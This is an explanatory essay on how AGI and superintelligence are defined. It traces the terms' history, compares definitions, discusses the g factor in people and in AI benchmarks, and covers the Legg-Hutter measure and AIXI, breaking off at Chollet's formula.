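# AGI, superintelligence and the problem of defining general intelligence

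## What the terms AGI and superintelligence mean and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad competence, usually at about human level. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or just superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, performs one kind of task, such as playing chess.

On almost any definition, a chess program is not an AGI, however well it plays, while a machine that outdid every person at every intellectual task would be both an AGI and a superintelligence. People disagree about the systems in between, and such systems now exist. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was close, as Musser reported that month in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Musser adds that the field achieved AGI several years ago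 by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

### How the words came into use

The idea of a machine more intelligent than any person is older than both terms. The British mathematician I. J. Good described one in 1965 and called it an "ultraintelligent machine". "Superintelligence" later became the usual name for the idea, largely through the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in a 1998 paper and as the title of a 2014 book.

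The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. *Nanotechnology and International Security* warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could upset the nuclear stalemate and start a new arms race. Gubrud needed a name for AI that could run a whole war economy. He defined it as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. He did not require the system to be conscious or to work like a brain.

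Gubrud also thought that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability, because a machine does not tire, has direct access to fast calculation and databases, and can be copied without another twenty years of schooling. He expected real systems to develop in unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". If he was right, "human-level AI" may describe a level of ability that no actual system ever has.

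The AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularized the term "artificial general intelligence" through a book he edited with his colleague Cassio Pennachin. As Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, they were working on the book around 2002, and its subject was AI with broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond". Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later cofounded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel "didn’t love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. The book appeared in the mid-2000s, and only afterwards did he learn of Gubrud's paper, which had already used the term.

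One of those alternatives was "strong AI", the term of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Goertzel had two objections to it. Its opposite is "weak AI", which is a poor description of a computer like Deep Blue that played strong chess. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" in John Searle's sense, for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General intelligence", by contrast, recalled the g factor, a statistical factor that summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Goertzel grants that "general" is also a problematic word, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, though some systems can still be more general than others.

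The term AGI emphasized breadth of ability. IBM's account of the term contrasts it with decades of progress on machines for single jobs, such as chess, medical diagnosis, forecasting or driving, which showed no intelligence outside their own domains. Breadth is separate from level of ability. As Musser points out, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs trained to predict text) were barely articulate but general. On this view, human ability is only a marker on the scale of levels, and Goertzel told Musser that it is "an arbitrary point".

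Human-level intelligence nevertheless became part of the definition of AGI. This built on an older tradition of talking about "human-level AI". In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson held that a system with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people get paid for (quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). Nilsson did not use the term AGI, but twenty years later the two terms had largely come to mean the same thing. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as the common name for the goal of human-level intelligence and warns that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus about what that goal is.

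Lately, "AGI" has come to mean still more capable systems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call ASI, or something about consciousness. OpenAI now emphasizes the term less than it did in 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### Three choices on which definitions differ

A definition of AGI has to specify whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) divides definitions along this line and finds a weakness in each group. Those based on tasks performed ignore the resources used to achieve that performance, and those based on learning don't specify what qualifies as learning, such as whether a few examples in a prompt are enough or whether further training counts.

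The second question is what range of tasks the system must cover. Goldfeder and colleagues find four answers: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. The third question is whether the system must match people or exceed them, which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists among the points that AI companies' definitions leave unclear. Two answers to the first question, four to the second and two to the third give sixteen possible definitions, before anyone has specified which humans set the standard.

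Three examples show how widely definitions can differ. The first comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The second, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), explicitly concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". The third is the learning type from *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*.

| Definition of AGI | Do or learn | Which tasks | Match or exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Do | Most economically valuable work | Exceed |
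| Hendrycks and colleagues: AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Do | Core cognitive abilities, without physical skills | Match |
| *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*: a system that can learn any intellectual task a human can learn, given reasonable experience | Learn | Every intellectual task that humans can learn | Match |

Suppose there are ten kinds of intellectual task, all of equal weight, and six of them make up the economically valuable work. System A works without supervision and beats people at five of those six. It fails at the other five of the ten, including remembering what happened last week, and no amount of training improves it. System A is an AGI by OpenAI's definition, because it beats people at most of the economically valuable work, but it is not an AGI by the other two definitions.

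System B starts with no skills, but with the training a person would get, it reaches ordinary competence at all ten tasks. It meets the learning definition from the start and the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues once it is trained. It never meets OpenAI's definition, because it doesn't outperform people at any task. Two observers could therefore agree on every fact about A and B and still disagree about which one is an AGI.

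*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts rather than a single threshold, and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will come to differences of definition. Two forecasts with different dates do not conflict if they are about different kinds of system, though forecasters also disagree about the facts.

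### Vagueness, ambiguity and jagged profiles

People often call "AGI" vague when they mean that it is ambiguous. A word is vague when it has borderline cases even though everyone agrees on its meaning. "Tall" is the standard example. A man of 150 cm is not tall and a man of 200 cm is, but there may be no answer for a man of 181 cm, even if we measure him again. "Broad competence" is also vague. A system that can do 5 tasks out of 1,000 lacks it and a system that can do 995 has it, but nobody can say exactly how many tasks are enough.

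The quarrel over System A looks like a verbal dispute, which disappears once both sides say what they mean by an ambiguous word. For example, if an American and an Englishman argue over whether their school has a football team, each may be right about his own game. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares prominent measures of AGI and concludes that they estimate different quantities rather than the same one.

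Ambiguity and vagueness need different remedies. Speakers can resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend. A vague term is still vague after they do, and the most anyone can do is draw a line, as the law does when it sets a voting age, and admit that it could have been a little higher or lower. The term AGI is both ambiguous and vague, so even after two speakers agree to use OpenAI's definition, they may still have to decide how to weigh one kind of work against another.

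A system has a jagged profile when it is far above humans on some tasks and below them on others. This is a property of the system, not of the word used to describe it. School marks are a rough analogy. Suppose one pupil gets 59 in both mathematics and French, while another gets 98 in mathematics and 20 in French. Both average 59. If mathematics counts for three quarters of the total, the uneven pupil's mark rises to 78.5, and if French does, it drops to 39.5. The even pupil's mark stays at 59 in both cases. With a pass mark of 50, the even pupil passes under any weighting, but whether the uneven pupil passes depends on the weights chosen.

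Current AI systems are uneven, like the second pupil. On the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, they do well on tasks that draw on stored knowledge but are badly deficient in long-term memory. The choice of tasks therefore matters far more for these systems than for a machine of even ability, which might well get the same result under most of the sixteen definitions.

### What a definition is for

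Some disputes about AGI go wrong early because the parties want a definition to do different things. The word "fish" shows how definitions can differ in this way. A dictionary of an earlier century could correctly report that English speakers called whales fish, and that report would be false if people did not talk that way. A licensing law can count crabs and oysters as fish if that helps its inspectors, and its definition can be useless or harmful, but not false. A zoologist can discover that whales belong with mammals, whatever people call them, and would be wrong if whales did not in fact belong in that group. These statements do not contradict one another, because each has to meet a different test.

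People writing about AI use definitions for all of these purposes. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* records existing usage, as a dictionary does, by collecting 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It also notes that people fix a term's meaning in order to build the technology, study its effects or regulate it. A definition fixed for a purpose can stop serving it. According to LawAI, export controls in the 1990s set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. The definition was clear, but as chips improved it soon stopped picking out the machines that worried regulators, who had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

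Aguilera Briones argues that most definitions of AGI set a standard but are worded as if they described a natural category. For example, to define AGI as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", somebody had to choose the humans, the tasks and the test conditions. He recommends making such choices openly, using the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, which replaces a loose everyday concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose.

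Objections to a definition can miss when they mistake its purpose. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition of AGI as inconsistent, arguing that economically valuable work is only a subset of tasks and so cannot be general. But OpenAI fixed that meaning for its own purposes, so the objection shows at most that the company chose a poor name. The objection is stronger if "general" is supposed to refer to a real property that some minds have and others lack. Goldfeder and colleagues answer the charge of quibbling by saying that a wrong name can mislead a whole field about its goal, which is a fair point about usefulness.

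It is harder to say whether such a property exists. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that anyone could define intelligence neutrally, because the word, like "health", carries judgments about which abilities are desirable. They are probably right, but a word that carries a judgment can still refer to something real, as "disease" does when it refers to malaria.

These terms raise three questions. Is anything generally intelligent, meaning that one ability or measurable property underlies its success at many different tasks, or are there only larger and smaller collections of skills? Is "human level" a usable standard when people differ so much from one another and each person's ability varies so much between tasks? And does superintelligence differ from AGI in kind or only in degree?

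## General intelligence in psychology

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether one ability underlies a person's success at many different tasks. The argument began with the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject, such as Classics or French, tended to do well in others and to be good at telling musical notes apart. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, took this as evidence of a general intelligence that contributes to all of these abilities.

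Scores on different mental tests correlate positively across test batteries, populations and cultures, as Krakauer recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Some of the correlations might have been negative if, for example, the time children spent on French verbs had left them less time for geometry.

### From correlations to g

Suppose a large group of people take three tests, in vocabulary, arithmetic and visual puzzles, and each pair of tests correlates at 0.5. (At 0, one score doesn't help predict the other, and at 1 it predicts the other exactly.) Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of their variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ. If we scale each test to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 3.

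The correlations are all the same, so the best weights are equal. The plain sum of the three scores has a variance of 6, which is 1 for each test plus twice 0.5 for each of the three pairs. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√3, which divides the variance by 3 and leaves 2. The first principal component therefore accounts for 2 of the 3 units of total variance, or two thirds. The other two components account for half a unit each.

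The share of variance that the first component explains depends on both the number of tests and how closely they correlate. For k tests that all correlate at r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Even three unrelated tests give one third, and ten tests that correlate at 0.5 give 55%. According to Krakauer, the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in people.

Factor analysis proper treats each score as the sum of a shared part and a part specific to the test. In Spearman's version, the shared part is g multiplied by a number called the test's loading, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. In our example, each loading is about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5, and g accounts for half the variance of each test. The principal component accounted for two thirds because it also included some of the variance specific to each test, so percentages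 from the two methods are not quite comparable.

Independently constructed batteries of tests yield g factors that correlate above 0.95, and g predicts job performance, education and health. It is much less clear what g is. Science News' *Essence of g* reports that Spearman thought it tapped into "mental energy". Arthur Jensen, a later defender of g, described it as processing speed or neural efficiency, and others have identified it with a network of brain regions. Krakauer separates the statistical regularity, "psychometric g", from the supposed cause, "psychological g". Few people dispute the regularity, but it may not have a single cause.

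### Three ways to do without a single ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that Spearman's correlations could arise without any general ability. In his model the mind contains many small processes, and how good a person is at one is unrelated to how good they are at another. Each test draws on a random half of them, and a person's score is the total strength of the processes in that half.

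Suppose there are 1,000 processes. Each test draws on about 500 of them, and any two tests share about 250. The expected correlation between two tests is the number of processes they share divided by the number each uses, 250/500, or 0.5. Three such tests have the same correlations as before, so the first component again accounts for two thirds of the variance.

The first component, which accounts for 55% of the variance, is unlikely to reflect a general intelligence made up of processes common to all the tests. With ten tests, a given process has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of belonging to all of them, so we should expect about one such process out of the thousand.

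Unequal correlations don't settle the matter either. If one test draws on 360 of 1,000 processes and another on 640, they share about 230, and the expected correlation is 230/√(360 × 640), or 0.48. Spearman's model gives the same figure if the loadings are 0.6 and 0.8, because a test that draws on a fraction p of the processes behaves like a test with a loading of √p. The close agreement between batteries doesn't settle it either. If each test draws on half the processes and g is measured by the total score on a battery, two separate batteries of twenty tests should correlate at 20/21, or about 0.95.

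The two models differ on how an intervention would affect test scores. On Spearman's view, raising a person's g would raise every score. In Thomson's model, strengthening one process would help only with the tests that use it, and there is no single underlying ability to strengthen. We cannot determine which model is right from correlations between test scores, so we would need other evidence, such as studies of training, development or the brain.

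Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations between abilities by how those abilities develop in childhood. Abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. For example, a good memory helps a child learn words, and a larger vocabulary then makes things easier to remember. In a simplified version with three abilities, each ends up at its own starting potential plus one fifth of the final levels of the other two. A child whose only advantage is one extra point of potential in memory finishes 1.11 points ahead in memory and 0.28 ahead in each of the others. If the three potentials are unrelated and vary equally across children, the final abilities correlate at exactly 0.5, which gives the same table of correlations as before even though nothing general existed at the start.

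Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's. Like Thomson, they hold that each test draws on many processes, but they add that some of these, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind, are used in far more tests than others. Also unlike in Thomson's theory, strength in one process doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, if a visual puzzle requires both attention and spatial skill, a person whose attention fails half the time will solve it at most half the time, however good their spatial skill. Weak attention therefore lowers scores on many otherwise unrelated tests, which makes the scores correlate. On this theory, g summarises the overlap and is not one of the processes.

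I don't think the positive manifold gives much support to any of these theories over the others, since all of them predict it.

### The hierarchy of abilities

Some pairs of mental tests correlate more strongly than others. Two vocabulary tests might correlate at 0.7, for example, while each correlates at only 0.4 with a test of visual puzzles. Factor analysis then finds several factors, one for each cluster of similar tests, and g is what those factors have in common.

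The standard classification of these clusters is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Cattell distinguished fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized knowledge, which they have learned. Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies arranged abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as knowing the meanings of words. The middle layer contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, crystallized knowledge, visual processing and short-term memory. The top layer is g. Hendrycks and colleagues built their AGI test on this theory.

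*Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with g at the top, and adds that specific abilities improve long-term predictions of life outcomes. Critics of g such as Louis Thurstone and Howard Gardner objected that a single factor discards this kind of information. They are right that two people with the same g can have quite different strengths, but g can still be a good summary of ability without capturing those differences.

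### Why g does not measure the generality of a mind

The g factor describes differences between people in a population. It doesn't explain what enables any one of them to do many different things. If a drug added 20 points to everyone's score on every test, people would be much more capable, but the correlations between tests would stay the same. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no differences to correlate and g would disappear, though each person could still learn a language, do sums and find the way home.

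A strong general factor can also appear among narrow machines. If someone timed fifty pocket calculators of different ages at addition, percentages and square roots, those with faster chips would be quicker at all three. The first principal component might then account for nearly all the variance in their times, even though the calculators can only do arithmetic.

For this reason we can't simply assume that a machine has g. Like a single person, a single AI system has no correlations between its scores. We need a population of systems to find a factor, and that factor describes how those systems differ. It may not be the factor found among people. A defender of psychological g could reply that the human factor reflects a real mechanism, and that a machine might have the same mechanism or something like it. That is possible, but we would have to look for the mechanism in the machine.

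Krakauer proposes that claims that a model is approaching AGI should be about correlations between benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), with one component coming to account for performance across them. This seems wrong as a test of capability. If every model scored full marks on every benchmark, the variance would fall to zero and the component would disappear, even though the models had become more capable.

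### The search for a general factor in AI models

Researchers have nevertheless looked for a general factor among AI models, using models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. The early studies covered language models much weaker than today's. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews several of them. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called language modeling, reasoning and comprehension. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues found that the first principal component accounted for about 80% of the variance in the scores of 77 models on 7 benchmarks.

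Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied 591 models on 12 tests. They found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance and was stronger than the one usually found in people. They did not call it artificial general intelligence, partly because they expected true AGI to be evident on spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

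The best-known attempt to put models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A plain average would have been misleading because most models had not been tested on most of the benchmarks. By September 2026 the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Included benchmarks*).

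The index uses a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an index of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second. The fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

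The formula gives each model only one capability score, so the index could not have revealed a second capability. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity. The index still predicts benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But its errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

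Principal component analysis can show whether there is a second dimension. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied it to the data behind the index, which then combined 39 benchmarks. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on the benchmarks that counted most. The second component was of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at working independently on a computer but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague who saw the weights said "it's Claude", and the five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models.

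Studies from 2026 mostly find a larger share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that explains 75% of the variance among 156 models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard of 421 model configurations, 96 of which had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component explained 79% of the variance among those 96. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had complete scores on a core set of five. For those 19, the share was 90%.

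| Study | Models analysed | Benchmarks | Variance carried by the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | from a pool of 39 | about half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

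Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is breaking up as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among the four models released from September 2024. This is very weak evidence, because random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

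### What training and the choice of benchmarks do to the result

Developers keep improving their models at many things at once, and this alone can produce a general factor. Suppose that old models average 40 on each of three benchmarks and new models average 60. Within each generation, each benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 10 and are independent of the scores on the other two. If we pool equal numbers of old and new models, half the variance on each benchmark comes from the gap between generations, and every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.5. The first component accounts for two thirds of the variance, as it did for our three mental tests, even though there is no general factor among models of the same generation.

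Something like this happens in the real data. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 within a category, but warns that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variance in the main factor. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the factor accounted for 59.6% of the variance that benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5%. The estimate is uncertain, and the true drop could be zero or more than 30 percentage points. The adjustment also removes real progress, so it may well overcorrect if later models are better because a single underlying ability has improved.

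Size has a similar effect. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely stood in for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), which has no counterpart in human testing. AI models are also not a random sample from a population, because companies may release only those that do well in internal tests. Companies also train their models on overlapping text from the internet and aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. All of this could make scores rise and fall together.

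The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. Suppose four mathematics benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.9, and a fifth benchmark, of spatial skill, is unrelated to any of them. The first component accounts for 3.7 of the 5 units of variance, or 74%. That looks like a strong general factor, but it does not reflect spatial skill. Real batteries are less lopsided, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that theirs probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight. *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests covering most aspects of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different range of tests.

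Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model could have an index of 160 on mathematics but only 155 overall. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 for the cybersecurity version. A highly specialised model can get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

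A single number captures much of the variation in models' performance. Zhu used models' scores on other benchmarks to predict their scores on four benchmarks of paid or practical work. A simple average accounted for 77% of the variance and three factors for 81%, but the average did better under some other statistical methods.

The question that divided Spearman and Thomson remains open for AI models. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance at all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and models are good at many things because developers have worked on each one. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did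 not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep world, but outsiders can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model because they don't know what is in its training data.

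## Two formal definitions of intelligence for any agent

The g factor describes how the members of a population differ, so it can't be used to score a machine on its own, but two well-known formal definitions of intelligence can. Shane Legg and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter define intelligence by how well an agent does across every environment that a computer could simulate. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI tests, defines it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

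### The Legg-Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) distilled many experts' definitions into an informal one, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To turn this into a formula, they had to specify what an agent is, what counts as achieving a goal, which environments to include and how much each one matters.

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and the environment is whatever responds to those actions. With each observation, the environment sends a reward, a number indicating how well things are going. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter use rewards because some agents, such as dogs, can't understand a task explained in words. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the player wins a dollar for each correct guess of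 the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

It isn't obvious how to weigh early rewards against late ones. Suppose one agent immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds as it explores and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter let each environment's rewards determine the weighting. They require only that the total reward an environment can give is at most 1, so an agent's expected total reward in any environment is between 0 and 1.

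The "wide range" consists of all computable environments. An environment is computable if a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, could calculate the probabilities of its responses. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing on a chosen universal Turing machine (one that can run any program). A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A random string of the same length almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself.

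Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is therefore

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in environment μ and the sum runs over all computable environments.

The chess computer Deep Blue has a very low score because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue fails in almost all others. A simple program that records which actions led to reward after each observation, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher even though it would be hopeless at chess. An environment's weight depends on its complexity rather than its difficulty, so an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does has little weight, even though it is very easy.

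Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test. If simple environments have more weight, agents that prefer simple explanations will do better on average.

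*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor, and the argument does seem to have a gap. Occam's razor is advice about what to believe when the evidence leaves several hypotheses open. It doesn't follow that success in a simple environment shows more intelligence than success in a complex one. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 20, and a realistic simulation of a hospital would take vastly more than 30. Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know whether a human would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. If a human might not, then a high score is quite different from what most people mean by AGI.

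### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had earlier described AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the score. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and initially gives each one the weight it has in the score, 2^(−K). After each observation, it shifts weight away from hypotheses that predicted something else. It then considers every possible sequence of future events and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

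For example, suppose only two hypotheses are left. The first takes 3 bits to describe and says that the left-hand button gives a reward. The second takes 5 bits and says that the right-hand button gives the same reward. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI treats the first as four times as likely and presses the left-hand button. If nothing happens, it rules out the first hypothesis and presses the right-hand button. No agent can have a higher score than AIXI, because AIXI maximises expected reward using the same weights that define the score.

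Neither the score nor AIXI is computable. To find K for an environment, we would have to know whether any shorter program also produces it. We could try running all the shorter programs, but some would run forever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can identify which. Even if we knew K, working through all possible futures would be impractical.

Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition rather than a test. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence, which is precise even though no finite set of checks can prove that a given sequence is random. In practice, someone could estimate an agent's score by testing it in a large sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's older C-Test uses such a measure to grade puzzles like those in IQ tests. The puzzle a, d, g, j (answer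 m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (answer g) has a complexity of 12.

The theory still has prominent supporters. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, treats "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

### Dependence on the reference machine

The most serious objection concerns the universal Turing machine used to measure K, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A earns 1 in the first environment only, while agent B earns 1 in each of the other two only. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.375, so A is more intelligent by this measure.

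A reference machine is like a programming language. One language can sort a list with a single command, while another needs a page of code. If we choose a different machine, on which the first environment takes 3 bits and the third takes 1, A's score drops to 0.125 and B's rises to 0.75. By this measure, B is now six times as intelligent as A, though neither agent has changed and both earn the same rewards as before.

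Any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to K. In our example, a two-bit translator is enough. But K is an exponent in the formula, so two bits can change a weight by a factor of 4, and ten bits by a factor of 1,024.

This matters less for a system that only makes predictions, because it learns from its mistakes, and bad starting weights add only a limited number of them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that there is no such limit for an agent that has to act, because it may never try the action that would show it was wrong.

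Their main example is a "dogmatic" set of weights. It favours a strange environment built around a rule of behaviour, which can be any rule that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the left-hand button. The environment behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule, but gives no more reward once it disobeys. We can choose a reference machine that gives this environment a hundred times the weight of all the normal ones together. AIXI then expects a reward of at most about 0.01 from disobeying, so it obeys whenever it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. It never discovers that disobeying wouldn't end its rewards, because the strange environment looks just like a normal one until the agent breaks the rule.

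An AIXI of this kind can do worse than chance. If the rule predicts coin tosses correctly only a third of the time, AIXI will still follow it, even though random guesses would be right half the time.

We can also keep an ordinary AIXI and instead give 99% of the score's weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter use similar methods to show that an agent that does nothing can come as close as we like to the highest possible score. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

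If we include all computable environments, every comparison of intelligence depends on how we weight them. Without weights, we could call one agent more intelligent than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens, because whenever two agents would act differently, one environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's, and another does the reverse.

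Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They answered that we should use a simple machine. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and they noted that natural choices of machine did not much affect their ranking of simple agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their own proofs are unnatural.

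Nobody has managed to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to find the simplest ones by looking at how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but his equations had no solution. We could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. Short translators don't necessarily exclude dogmatic weights either, since the translator in one direction in the example above is only seven bits long.

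The defence partly succeeds. No basket of goods is uniquely correct for a cost-of-living index, but one that contained only saffron would be a bad choice. Similarly, a reference machine that makes one peculiar environment simpler than everything else is a bad choice, and Deep Blue would score low on any sensible reference machine. But the objection does show that no single scale ranks every possible mind. Whether A is more intelligent than B can depend on what we decide to count, as with the uneven pupil's marks in mathematics and French.

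### Chollet's definition

Chollet accepts this conclusion from the start. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale and argues that a measure of intelligence must have a stated scope, meaning a range of tasks. The value of each task is subjective, and for AI he recommends the tasks that matter to people. Within that scope, a system's intelligence is its efficiency at acquiring skill, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. For a single task, we can simplify his formula to

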